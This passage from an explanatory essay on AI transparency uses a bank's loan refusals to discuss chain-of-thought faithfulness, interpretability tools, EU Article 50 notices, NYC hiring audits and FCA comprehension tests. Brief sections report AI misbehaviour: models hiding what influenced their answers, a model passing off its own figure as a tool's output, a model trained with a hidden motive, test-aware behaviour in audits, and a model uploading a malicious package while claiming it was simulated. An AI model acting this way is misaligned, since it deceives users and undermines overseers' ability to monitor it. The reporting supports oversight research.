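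In a study published in March 2026, Young repeated the main test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, about 29% of the runs that contained a hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%), followed by hints that invited them to agree with someone's opinion (53.9%). The failure to acknowledge opinions would matter to the bank if a branch manager's opinion appeared in the applicant's file.

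These figures come from different models, and the result depends on who or what decides whether a text "acknowledges" a hint, so they don't show a rise from 25% to 90% in a year. Young used pattern matching followed by a panel of three language models. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that invited agreement, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than they would have by chance. Differences in method are too small to explain the 50-point gap between the best and worst models, but they could explain a ten-point gap between two studies.

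The kind of hint matters even more. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A developer could therefore get almost any acknowledgment rate by choosing the hints, so readers need to know which hints were used.

A more basic problem is that the newest commercial models may write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, as its system card reports. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and Fortune (2026) adds that Astra does part of its reasoning in a form other than natural language. The bank should therefore not assume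 that a hint-test result still holds after the provider replaces the model with a newer one.

### Asking the model for its reasons

The loan officer can also ask the model afterwards why it recommended refusal. This takes almost no effort, and anyone who can send the model a message can do it. But the model writes its answer as new text, with the letter and its recommendation as input. The model can give a good argument for refusing the loan without any record of what led to the recommendation.

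*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers on reading models' internal activity, describes this problem in another setting. The researchers wanted to know whether a model had registered, while it worked, that it was in a test. They point out that if a researcher asks the model afterwards, it can draw new inferences from the whole conversation, including clues it had not combined at the time. The researcher also has to rely on the model to report honestly.

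Models' self-reports are sometimes informative. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the interpretability team's research page, summarises an October 2025 paper that found evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. In experiments of this kind, researchers insert a pattern of activity that represents a concept they have chosen, then ask the model about it, so they can check its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that models "sometimes" report the inserted content correctly. This is some evidence that models have access to their own states, but it doesn't show that a model can identify which sentence in a letter led it to recommend refusal.

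The bank can test a self-report by treating it as a prediction. If the model's answer is that it would have recommended the loan had the applicant's debts been half as large, the bank can halve the debts in the letter and run the model again several times. If the bank does this for 50 refused applicants and the predicted change occurs for only 20, officers should not use these answers as advice. Even if the change occurred for all 50, the test would not show whether other changes, which the model never mentioned, would also have led it to recommend the loan.

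A chatbot on the bank's website is a worse source still if a separate credit model made the decision, because the chatbot has no access to that model's calculation. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her, the chatbot can answer faithfully only if the bank gives it the recorded reasons. Otherwise it will probably give her common reasons for refusing loans, which may sound right but have nothing to do with her case.

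### Tracing circuits

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Tracing a circuit means finding out which activations led to a particular output. Researchers often begin by training a sparse autoencoder, a second model that splits activations into units, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 91. They can then draw an attribution graph, which estimates how much each unit contributed to the next word.

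Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a graph to investigate a fault in Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. This was misleading, because a user would have assumed that the answer came from the tool. The graph showed that the model had already computed an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that this earlier result outweighed the tool's output.

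This kind of analysis requires the model's weights. Relins and Birks point out that an organisation that uses a proprietary model over the internet can't access its internal activity, and commercial developers have strong reasons not to provide that access. The bank could run an open-weight model and hire specialists, but it would more realistically depend on what the developer or an auditor publishes.

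Testers check a circuit by strengthening or weakening the units that the explanation names and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. They also need a comparison, because these methods can find patterns where there are none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper recommends testing each explanation against specific alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. For the arithmetic case, an alternative might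 be that the model ignores tool results generally, whether or not it has computed its own answer.

### Translating activations into text

A natural language autoencoder produces a description that people can read without special training. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V turns an activation *h* into a short text, and the reconstructor R tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the two together to minimise the average squared error:

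L = E ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

They report quality as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. A value of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The formula rewards reconstruction whether or not the descriptions are true. The two copies could in principle develop a private code that carried the information in the order of the sentences rather than in their meaning. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

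The researchers also edited descriptions to test whether the model's behaviour would change to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description indicated that it would use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

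The most convincing check on the descriptions came from the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model's activity represented the user as a non-native speaker of English well before the model switched languages. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

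Individual claims in the descriptions are often false. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't contain. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several points in the text were more reliable than those that appeared once. Readers can check claims about the passage against its text, but they can't check claims about what the model was inferring this way, so the researchers look for confirmation from other methods.

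*Natural Language Autoencoders*, Anthropic's summary of the work for a general audience, reports a test on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Automated auditors that had the new tool but not the training data identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges that the method takes a lot of computation because it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. An auditor could use it on a few disputed loan recommendations, but the bank couldn't run it on every word of every letter.

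If the description for the applicant's letter repeatedly mentioned an unstable address, the bank would have reason to rerun the letter without the sentence about her moves. It should base its explanation to her on the result of the rerun.

### Where internal analysis stands

In an update published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models' mechanisms completely. This has proved difficult, while translating models' internal activity into text is proving feasible. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical work.

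Some researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, are more hopeful about mechanisms. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied neurons, the small units of computation in a network, and found them sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Many researchers had thought neurons too tangled to study directly, so they turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that these researchers misread the early evidence and that most neurons can now be understood in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, auditors will have a better starting point, but describing each neuron still falls well short of explaining how thousands of them combined to produce one refusal.

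Outsiders can already try some of the tools. Anthropic has released both code and trained autoencoders for several open-weight models. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. They link to a public demonstration on an open-weight model and ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

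Findings from internal analysis have also begun to appear in system cards, where they can be hard to interpret. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts from its automated behavioural audits scored 6 or more out of 10 for "evaluation awareness". An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test and whether this shaped a choice. A score of 2 to 5 could mean weak evidence, or clear awareness with no link to anything the model did. The share of transcripts in which the model registered a test could therefore be much higher than 43%. In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card also gives little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, a reader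 knows that the audit results may be too favourable or too harsh, but not by how much.

### The illusion of explainability

Relins and Birks argue that a language model's fluent justifications are more dangerous than no explanation, because a risk score looks like something to check while a well-written analysis reads like a colleague's work. A police officer who reads a model's summary of the risk a person poses cannot tell whether the stated reasons produced the assessment or are merely the most plausible ones. Relins and Birks draw on Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that models' stated reasoning often left out what had determined the answer, and on Arcuschin and colleagues, who found such rationalisations in realistic use as well as in experiments. Relins and Birks ran no experiment themselves. They infer the officer's difficulty from this earlier work, which is reasonable because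 people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it.

Other researchers reply that reasoning text can be useful without being a complete record. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's chain of thought can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than looking only at its actions and outputs. Young attributes a similar view to Baker and colleagues, who distinguish reasoning that exactly matches the model's computation from reasoning that is only a good indicator of what the model will do.

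A hypothetical example shows how far both sides can be right. Suppose the bank's model makes 1,000 recommendations about people who have moved recently, and the moves influence 100 of those recommendations. The chain of thought gives the moves as a reason in 25 of those 100 cases, the same rate as in the hint test above, and wrongly does so in 9 of the other 900.

| | Reasoning gives the moves as a reason | Reasoning does not | Total |
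| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves influenced the recommendation | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Moves did not | 9 | 891 | 900 |

When the text gives the moves as a reason, they did have an influence in 25 of 34 cases, or 74%. Without the text, the officer could only have put the chance at 10%, so a mention is very informative. When the text doesn't mention the moves, they still had an influence in 75 of 966 cases, or about 8%. That is only slightly below 10%, so the officer learns almost nothing from an omission. If the text mentioned the moves in 90 of the 100 cases where they had an influence, an omission would be much more informative, because the moves would have mattered in only about 1% of the cases that didn't mention them.

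The bank should therefore search its logs for reasons it would not want the model to use, and investigate each one by rerunning the model. It should not treat a chain of thought with no such reasons as proof that the recommendation was sound, or copy the reasoning into the applicant's letter as the explanation. The argument about illusion is strongest against copying the reasoning into the letter, because the applicant sees only one text and cannot test it.

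A model's stated reason can also be informative without being credible. Anthropic's account of cybersecurity incidents involving its models describes how Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly stated that it was working in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. The chain of thought showed investigators which claim accompanied the action, but they needed the evidence from the environment to see that the claim was a poor justification.

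Relins and Birks recommend that public services use a narrow tool wherever one can do the job, and record their reasons if they choose a general-purpose model instead. This is good advice for the bank too, since it already has a scoring model whose explanations it can test. They would also treat a system as general-purpose if a language model performs any step in it. For example, a language model might read the applicant's bank statements and record a missed payment, and a published scorecard might then subtract 50 points. The explanation of the 50 points would be faithful to the scorecard, but the applicant would also need to see which line in her statement the language model took for a missed payment.

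## Accessible and understandable: delivering the information and testing comprehension

Information is accessible to people who can find, obtain and use it, and understandable to people who grasp what it means. A disclosure can have one of these qualities without the other. If a bank explains its refusals clearly on a page that only customers can open, a refused applicant without an account can't read the explanation. If the bank sends her the credit model's formula, she has the information but probably can't follow it.

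Some definitions merge accessibility and understandability. *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), a University of California, Berkeley playbook for managers, describes accessible information as "understandable and usable by all relevant stakeholders", whatever their expertise, resources or ability. That is a sensible goal, but merging the two makes faults harder to diagnose. If an applicant complains that a letter is "inaccessible", the bank needs to know whether to rewrite it or send it differently.

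"Accessible" can mean easy to get or usable by disabled people. The definition of transparency that the AI Standards Hub posted doesn't specify which sense applies, but Article 50(5) of the AI Act refers to "applicable accessibility requirements", meaning the rules that protect disabled people. A disclosure should be accessible in both senses. For example, an applicant can easily download a refusal letter that a bank has scanned as an image, but a blind applicant's screen reader may be unable to read it.

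### Timing, place, language, format and cost

Information has to arrive while the recipient can still use it. Suppose the bank allows applicants 14 days to ask for a review of a refusal, but explains its reasons only on request. The GDPR gives the bank a month to answer such a request, and up to two more months in complicated cases. An applicant could therefore receive a good explanation after the deadline for requesting a review. The bank can avoid this by putting the reasons in the refusal letter, or by starting the 14 days when the explanation arrives.

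The letter is also the best place for the reasons because she will read it anyway. A web page works only if she knows it exists and can find it.

The EU's guidance on Article 50 shows why translations need to be ready on time. The European Commission (2026) approved the text on 20 July 2026 but postponed formal adoption until all the translations were ready. The duties applied from 2 August, so companies that needed the guidance in another language had less than two weeks, or no time at all, to read it before they had to comply. By early November, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offered 23 of the EU's 24 official languages. A bank with many customers who read another language should have the translation ready when it starts using the system.

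Format also matters to people who don't use screen readers. An applicant may want to show the letter to a debt adviser, which is easy with a printed page or a file but awkward with a message that disappears when she closes the bank's app. The GDPR generally entitles her to a free explanation, but she may still have to spend time searching, phoning or proving her identity, and many people will give up well before an hour has passed.

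### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 contains the AI Act's most detailed rules on delivering information to the public. It covers four situations.

| Situation | Who must act | What has to happen | Main exception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An AI system, such as a chatbot, interacts directly with people | provider | people learn that they are dealing with AI | this is obvious |
| An AI system generates or alters images, audio, video or text | provider | the output carries a mark that software can detect | the system only helps with standard editing |
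| A system recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data | deployer | the people exposed to it learn that it is operating | the law permits it for detecting crime |
| A deployer publishes a deepfake, or AI-written text on a matter of public interest | deployer | the deployer discloses that AI produced or altered it | for text, a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |

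People must get this information in a "clear and distinguishable manner" by the time they first interact with the system or see its output. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, interpret "clear" as noticeable, easy to understand and accessible, including to people with disabilities. Information is "distinguishable" if people can easily tell it apart from what surrounds it. A notice fails if people would easily miss it in normal use, for instance because it is only in a manual, in the terms of use or beneath several layers of menus.

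The guidelines also list kinds of notice that are not enough by themselves. Applied to the chatbot on the bank's website, they give results like these:

| Notice | Enough by itself? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sentence in the terms and conditions | no | customers rarely read them |
| "Services on this website use AI" | no | it doesn't identify the chatbot |
| "Hello, I'm Anna, your assistant" | no | Anna could be a person |
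| "This system uses LLMs" | no | it names a technology without explaining what that means for the customer |
| "You are chatting with an AI system", above the box where the customer types | usually | she sees it before she starts, and it is specific |

One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough. The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, and its examples include financial advice and complaints handling, so a chatbot that discusses refused loans would probably need them. More notices aren't always better, because people stop noticing banners they see everywhere. Providers also have to plan for the system's likely users. If the general public can use the bank's chatbot, the provider should assume that some users will be elderly, disabled or unused to AI, and it will find it hard to argue that they will obviously know they are talking to an AI.

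The European Commission holds that Article 50 adds no accessibility requirements of its own. Providers and deployers have to check whether existing accessibility rules apply, such as the directive on public bodies' websites and apps or the wider one on products and services. But the Commission reads "clear" to include accessibility to disabled people, so a provider whose chatbot falls outside both directives could still breach Article 50 if a blind customer had no way to perceive the notice. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

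These rules ensure that information is delivered well, but they cover very little of it. The applicant would learn that the chatbot is an AI system, but Article 50 does not require anyone to tell her that a model scored her application, because she never interacts with that model and the guidelines exclude decision-support systems that work in the background. Her right to an explanation comes from the GDPR and Article 86. The guidelines' tests are still useful for judging that explanation, because a bank that hid its reasons beneath three menus would struggle to claim it had explained its decision.

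### Public registers

A register gathers disclosures from many organisations in one place, so readers do not have to search each organisation's website. In the UK, central government departments and some other public bodies publish records of their tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. A record starts with a short description for general readers, followed by details for specialists.

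Registers are most useful to journalists, researchers and campaigners, who can compare entries and notice patterns. They are less useful to someone who has just received a decision and doesn't know which tool was involved. The decision letter could give the register's address and the name of the entry. The loan applicant would find nothing about her bank in the British register, because the bank is a private company.

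A register can also be easy to search but incomplete. New York City publishes a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use. According to City & State (2026), the state Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found that the city relied on agencies to report their own tools. A city spokesperson replied that the list published in March contained a record number of tools. The length of the list doesn't show how many tools are missing, but an auditor could estimate that number by comparing the list with a sample of the agencies' software purchases.

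### The search for New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission an independent audit for race and gender bias every year. They must post the audit report on their website and notify candidates that they use the tool. The law is supposed to let job seekers make informed choices, but without a central register, that depends on their finding each employer's documents and understanding them.

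*Null Compliance* (2024) tested whether job seekers could find employers' documents. Researchers trained 155 students at Cornell University to search as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers.

| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
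| Had no openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for a report, and they often ran out of time. Some employers put the documents in the footer of their website, others under frequently asked questions or in a drop-down menu. The documents were also easy to confuse with privacy notices, diversity statements and pay audits. Only 31% of the documents that students thought might be audit reports were audit reports.

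These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, for example because its score counts for more than any other criterion, so two companies can use identical software and have different duties. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool meets this test. If a report is missing, the employer may use no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, may have posted the report where the researchers couldn't find it, or may be breaking the law. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell which explanation is right.

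They also asked the employers directly. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audit reports that the students had not found. The count of notices is probably also too low, because the students did not apply for jobs and so could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

Lawmakers could remove much of this uncertainty with a simple change, requiring every employer to post a statement at a standard web address that either links to its audit or declares that it uses no tool the law covers. A few employers already publish such denials voluntarily. Regulators could check the denials, and job seekers would need one click instead of 19.

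The reports the students did find were hard to use. Most of the 13 unique reports were PDF files with tables of "impact ratios" and very little explanation. An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24 / 30 = 0.8. American employers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, although it does not prove discrimination. According to *Null Compliance*, none of the reports explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply.

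The published reports may not be typical either. Only nine of their 386 ratios were below 0.8, while auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. An employer with a bad result has a reason to keep it private, because a rejected candidate could use the report in court. So even a job seeker who found every published report might get too favourable an impression of these tools.

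Later official findings suggest that complaining was no easier than searching. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, summarises an audit of the law's enforcement that the state Comptroller published in December 2025. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem in the published bias audits of 32 companies, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

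The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's briefing, reports that by November 2026 the department had more money and staff, a new data-analysis division and a commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. Algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. Repeating the students' search would be an easy way to find out whether these changes have made the audits easier to find.

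### Whether explanations help people judge decisions

People can follow every sentence of an explanation and still be unable to use it. Researchers therefore test understanding with tasks, such as predicting a model's output or spotting a wrong decision. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) used both tasks in experiments with 3,800 participants and models that estimated apartment prices. Participants were better at predicting a model's estimates when it had only a few features and they could see its workings. But seeing a model's workings made participants worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

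The closest evidence to the loan case comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services in the UK. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, randomly assigned 8,860 British adults to one of four types of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it did not use, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants. The second listed only the features the algorithm had used, with the importance of each and the direction of its effect. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule to that.

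Each participant then read five invented credit applications, imagining that they were the applicant, and either accepted or challenged the algorithm's decision. They earned money for correct answers. Two of the decisions were correct, and the other three were mistaken refusals. In the first mistaken refusal, the algorithm had used a debt-collection record that did not belong to the applicant. In the second, it had relied entirely on a single debt-collection record and left out favourable facts, including an income of £180,000. In the third, it had not taken into account an income of £280,000.

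| | All available data | Features used | Combination | Combination and rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judged correctly, all five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged the refusal based on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Identified the most important feature | 67% | 85% | 83% | 85% |
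| Identified how the lender used the algorithm | 46% | 41% | 45% | 34% |

Participants who saw the features and the rule knew more about what drove the decision, but they were much less likely to challenge a bad one. In the case of the single debt record, adding the rule to an otherwise identical explanation reduced correct challenges from 71% to 59%. These percentages may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

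Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the rule is good. In the loan case, an applicant with a score of 560 who reads "We refuse everyone who scores below 620" might confirm that 560 is less than 620 and accept the refusal. When the data were wrong, they suggest, people found the mistake slightly more easily when they had fewer items to check. They present both as hypotheses, since the experiment did not test them.

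The experiment is large and well controlled, but it has an important weakness. No record shows which refusals were mistaken because the algorithm gave too little weight to income, so the researchers classified refusals as mistaken by comparing them with their own predictions of who would miss a payment. Both applicants whose data the algorithm weighed badly had very high incomes. Participants who simply felt that high earners deserve credit would have answered correctly in both cases, and an explanation of the algorithm might have led them to abandon a guess that happened to be right. If the researchers had included a high earner whom the algorithm correctly refused, the participants given the shortest account of its logic might have done worse.

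The results therefore support adding to the reasons, which the bank must give in any case, rather than withholding them. A letter could list the data behind the refusal and invite the applicant to dispute the data or the weight the bank gave them. For example, it could say, "We counted one missed payment against you. If this record is wrong, or if there were special circumstances, you can ask for a review." This makes clear that the rule is open to challenge, though the bank would have to test whether this wording works.

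### Feeling informed

The FCA's participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings were a bad guide to their performance. Of those who saw the decision rule, 78% thought they had enough information, compared with 62% of those who saw only the list of available data. They were also somewhat more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision (76% against 72%), but they judged fewer decisions correctly. If the bank had chosen the letter that applicants found most satisfactory, they would have been least able to spot a mistake.

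A familiar figure can create the same false sense of understanding. In April 2026 the FCA published an experiment on the annual percentage rate (APR), which expresses the yearly cost of credit as a percentage. Participants understood APR poorly and misunderstood how the length of a loan affects its total cost. Many still relied on APR to decide which product was cheaper, assuming that a lower rate meant a lower total cost. That assumption can be wrong when the loans last for different periods. For £5,000 repaid in equal monthly payments, a five-year loan at 8% costs about £1,040 in interest, while a two-year loan at 10% costs about £510.

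A credit score could mislead the applicant in a similar way. If the letter gives her score as 560 and the minimum as 620, she may look for any improvement worth 60 points. In the invented model, only clearing her debt would gain that much, but she could understand both numbers and still not know to do that.

### How to test a letter

The UK's Consumer Duty requires financial firms, where appropriate, to test whether their communications help customers make informed decisions. A firm could test comprehension of the refusal letter as follows.

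1. Write down what an applicant should be able to do after reading the letter, such as choose a useful change, spot a wrong record or request a review. Turn each task into a question with a right answer.
2. Decide what share of readers has to succeed before the bank will use the letter. If the bank chooses the threshold afterwards, it can declare almost any result good enough.
3. Recruit people like the applicants, including people with little formal education, people reading in a second language and people who use screen readers. The bank's own staff already know too much.
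4. Divide them at random into two groups. Give one group the letter and the details of an invented application. Give the other the same details and the news of the refusal, but no letter.
5. Let people keep the letter while they answer, as they would at home. Ask them to rate it only after they have completed the tasks, and count anyone who gives up as a wrong answer.
6. Revise the letter where people went wrong, then test the new version on new readers.

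Suppose the bank tests its letter to the applicant with low income, high debt and a missed payment on 80 people, 40 in each group. It asks which change would have led to approval: a higher income, low debt or no missed payment. The right answer is low debt. Of the 40 people with the letter, 26 choose it, compared with 14 of the 40 without. The difference is

26/40 − 14/40 = 65% − 35% = 30 percentage points

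With so few readers, chance could account for some of this. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference would typically vary between repeated tests, is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 40 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 40) ≈ 0.107, or 10.7 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result:

30 ± 1.96 × 10.7 ≈ 9 to 51 points

So the letter very probably helps, but we can't tell from this test whether it helps a little or a lot. With 160 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to about 20 to 40 points.

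The 35% in the group without the letter is about what guessing would produce, since there were three options. Some readers of the letter must have guessed too. If those who learned nothing from it chose correctly 35% of the time, the share who learned the answer from the letter is about

(65 − 35) / (100 − 35) ≈ 46%

More than half of the readers therefore learned nothing useful from the letter on this point. Reporting only "65% answered correctly" would make the letter look better than it is, and reporting only the 30-point improvement would hide the 14 readers who still chose the wrong answer. The bank should report both groups' results and the interval.

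One correct answer is also weak evidence that someone understands, because a reader can find the words "with low debt" in the letter and match them to an option. A harder question would be, "Suppose she clears the missed payment and nothing else changes. Will the bank approve her?" The answer is no, because she would score 610. Another question could describe an applicant whose bank statements show that she paid on time, and ask what she should do about the letter. Someone who answers "clear the missed payment" has followed the letter's advice without noticing that it is based on an error.

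Comparing two versions of a letter usually takes more people than comparing a letter with no letter, because the difference is smaller. If 50% of readers would succeed with the old version and 65% with the new one, the bank needs about 170 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports that the FCA planned its experiment with the same 80% target and estimated the starting success rate in a pre-test. The FCA also divided the 5% threshold among its three main comparisons, because each additional comparison raises the chance of a false positive. A bank that tests three new letters against the old one should also divide its threshold.

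Reading the letter in this test is still easier than reading it in real life. Paid volunteers read carefully and have lost nothing, whereas a refused applicant may be upset, hurried or worried about rent. The bank can check the test result against later outcomes, such as how many people request a review, how many find an error, and how many phone with a question the letter was supposed to answer.

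### Layered notices

A layered notice starts with a short summary and leads to more detail for those who want it. It lets one disclosure serve several readers, once the bank has decided who needs which information. For the refused applicant it might look like this:

| Layer | Contents | Likely reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First page of the letter | the refusal, the data that counted against her, the change that would have led to approval, how to dispute the decision and by when | the applicant |
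| Attached pages | all the data used and their sources, other changes the bank tested | an applicant who suspects an error |
| Linked document | how the model works, its error rates by group, how the bank tested its explanations | a debt adviser, lawyer or journalist |

The evidence for layering is mixed. In the FCA's experiment, shorter explanations made wrong data slightly easier to spot, which suggests a short first page would help. But in a 2009 study of privacy policies with 749 internet users, McDonald, Reeder, Kelley and Cranor found that people who read layered policies answered questions faster than readers of ordinary ones, but less accurately. People may stop after the summary and assume it covers everything.

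Many will never open the lower layers. In the Berkeley survey of 400 people, Smith and Luka report, only 32% of end-users had ever looked at a model card. The bank should therefore calculate how many applicants a lower layer will reach. If 20% open the attached pages and 65% of those understand them, only 13% of all applicants will have understood what is there:

0.20 × 0.65 = 13%

The first page should therefore contain everything an applicant needs to protect her interests, and the lower layers should add supporting detail. The European Commission's rule against hiding notices beneath menus has the same effect for chatbots. The first page should include the data that counted against the applicant. More than nine in ten of the FCA's participants challenged the refusal based on a false debt record, but they had the record and the applicant's true details side by side. If the bank lists a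 mistaken missed payment only in an attachment, most applicants will never have the chance to notice it.

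## Judging a finished disclosure when the five qualities conflict

An assessor has to score a finished disclosure on all five qualities, and a change that raises one score can lower another. The assessor may be the bank's own compliance officer or an outsider, such as a regulator or debt adviser.

### Where the qualifiers conflict

Completeness often conflicts with ease of understanding. A table of every possible score has eight rows for the invented loan model, but with 20 yes-or-no features it would have more than a million. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes how hard it is to explain neural networks accurately, comprehensively and accessibly at once, and concludes that an explanation of a whole model can't be a short, easy document. Organisations can also exploit this conflict. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, a critique of transparency as an ideal,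 give the example of an organisation that answers a request for its records by printing them all on hundreds of reams of paper, so that finding the incriminating page among them could take months.

Faithfulness can conflict with simplicity. The rule "refuse anyone with two or more problems" is easy to remember but wrong about one kind of applicant. A writer can often avoid this conflict by making a narrower claim, such as "We would have approved you if your debt had been low", instead of a rougher one. A narrower claim doesn't work for a reader who wants to know how the whole model behaves, since the true answer may be long.

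According to *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), the group that drafted IEEE 7001, the engineering standard on transparency, debated whether a system should supply an explanation or only a log of what it did. An explanation is easier to follow, but it is an interpretation and can introduce errors that the log does not contain.

Information that one reader needs can also make a disclosure harder for another to use. A regulator wants refusal rates by district, but including them would push the applicant's own reasons further down the page. Separate documents solve most such conflicts, but not those where informing one reader would harm someone else. In the case of CK, the woman refused a phone contract, an expert wanted a list of other scores that could contain other people's personal data. Under the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling (2025), an authority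 or a court decides how much of such data the person may see, as it does with trade secrets.

### A minimum on each qualifier, or a trade

Suppose an assessor scores each of the five qualities from 0 to 4. A well-written letter that gives a false reason might get 0 for "faithful" and 4 for everything else, an average of 3.2. A decent letter with 3 for everything averages 3.0. If high scores can offset low ones, the false letter ranks higher. If a disclosure must score at least 2 on each quality, the false letter fails and the decent one passes.

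The five-part definition joins its adjectives with "and", which favours requiring a disclosure to meet a minimum on each quality. The way people use disclosures also favours this, because clarity doesn't help an applicant if the reason she reads is false, and it may leave her worse off by making her act on that reason with more confidence. The Court of Justice also treats its requirements as cumulative, since an explanation must describe the procedure actually applied and be concise and intelligible.

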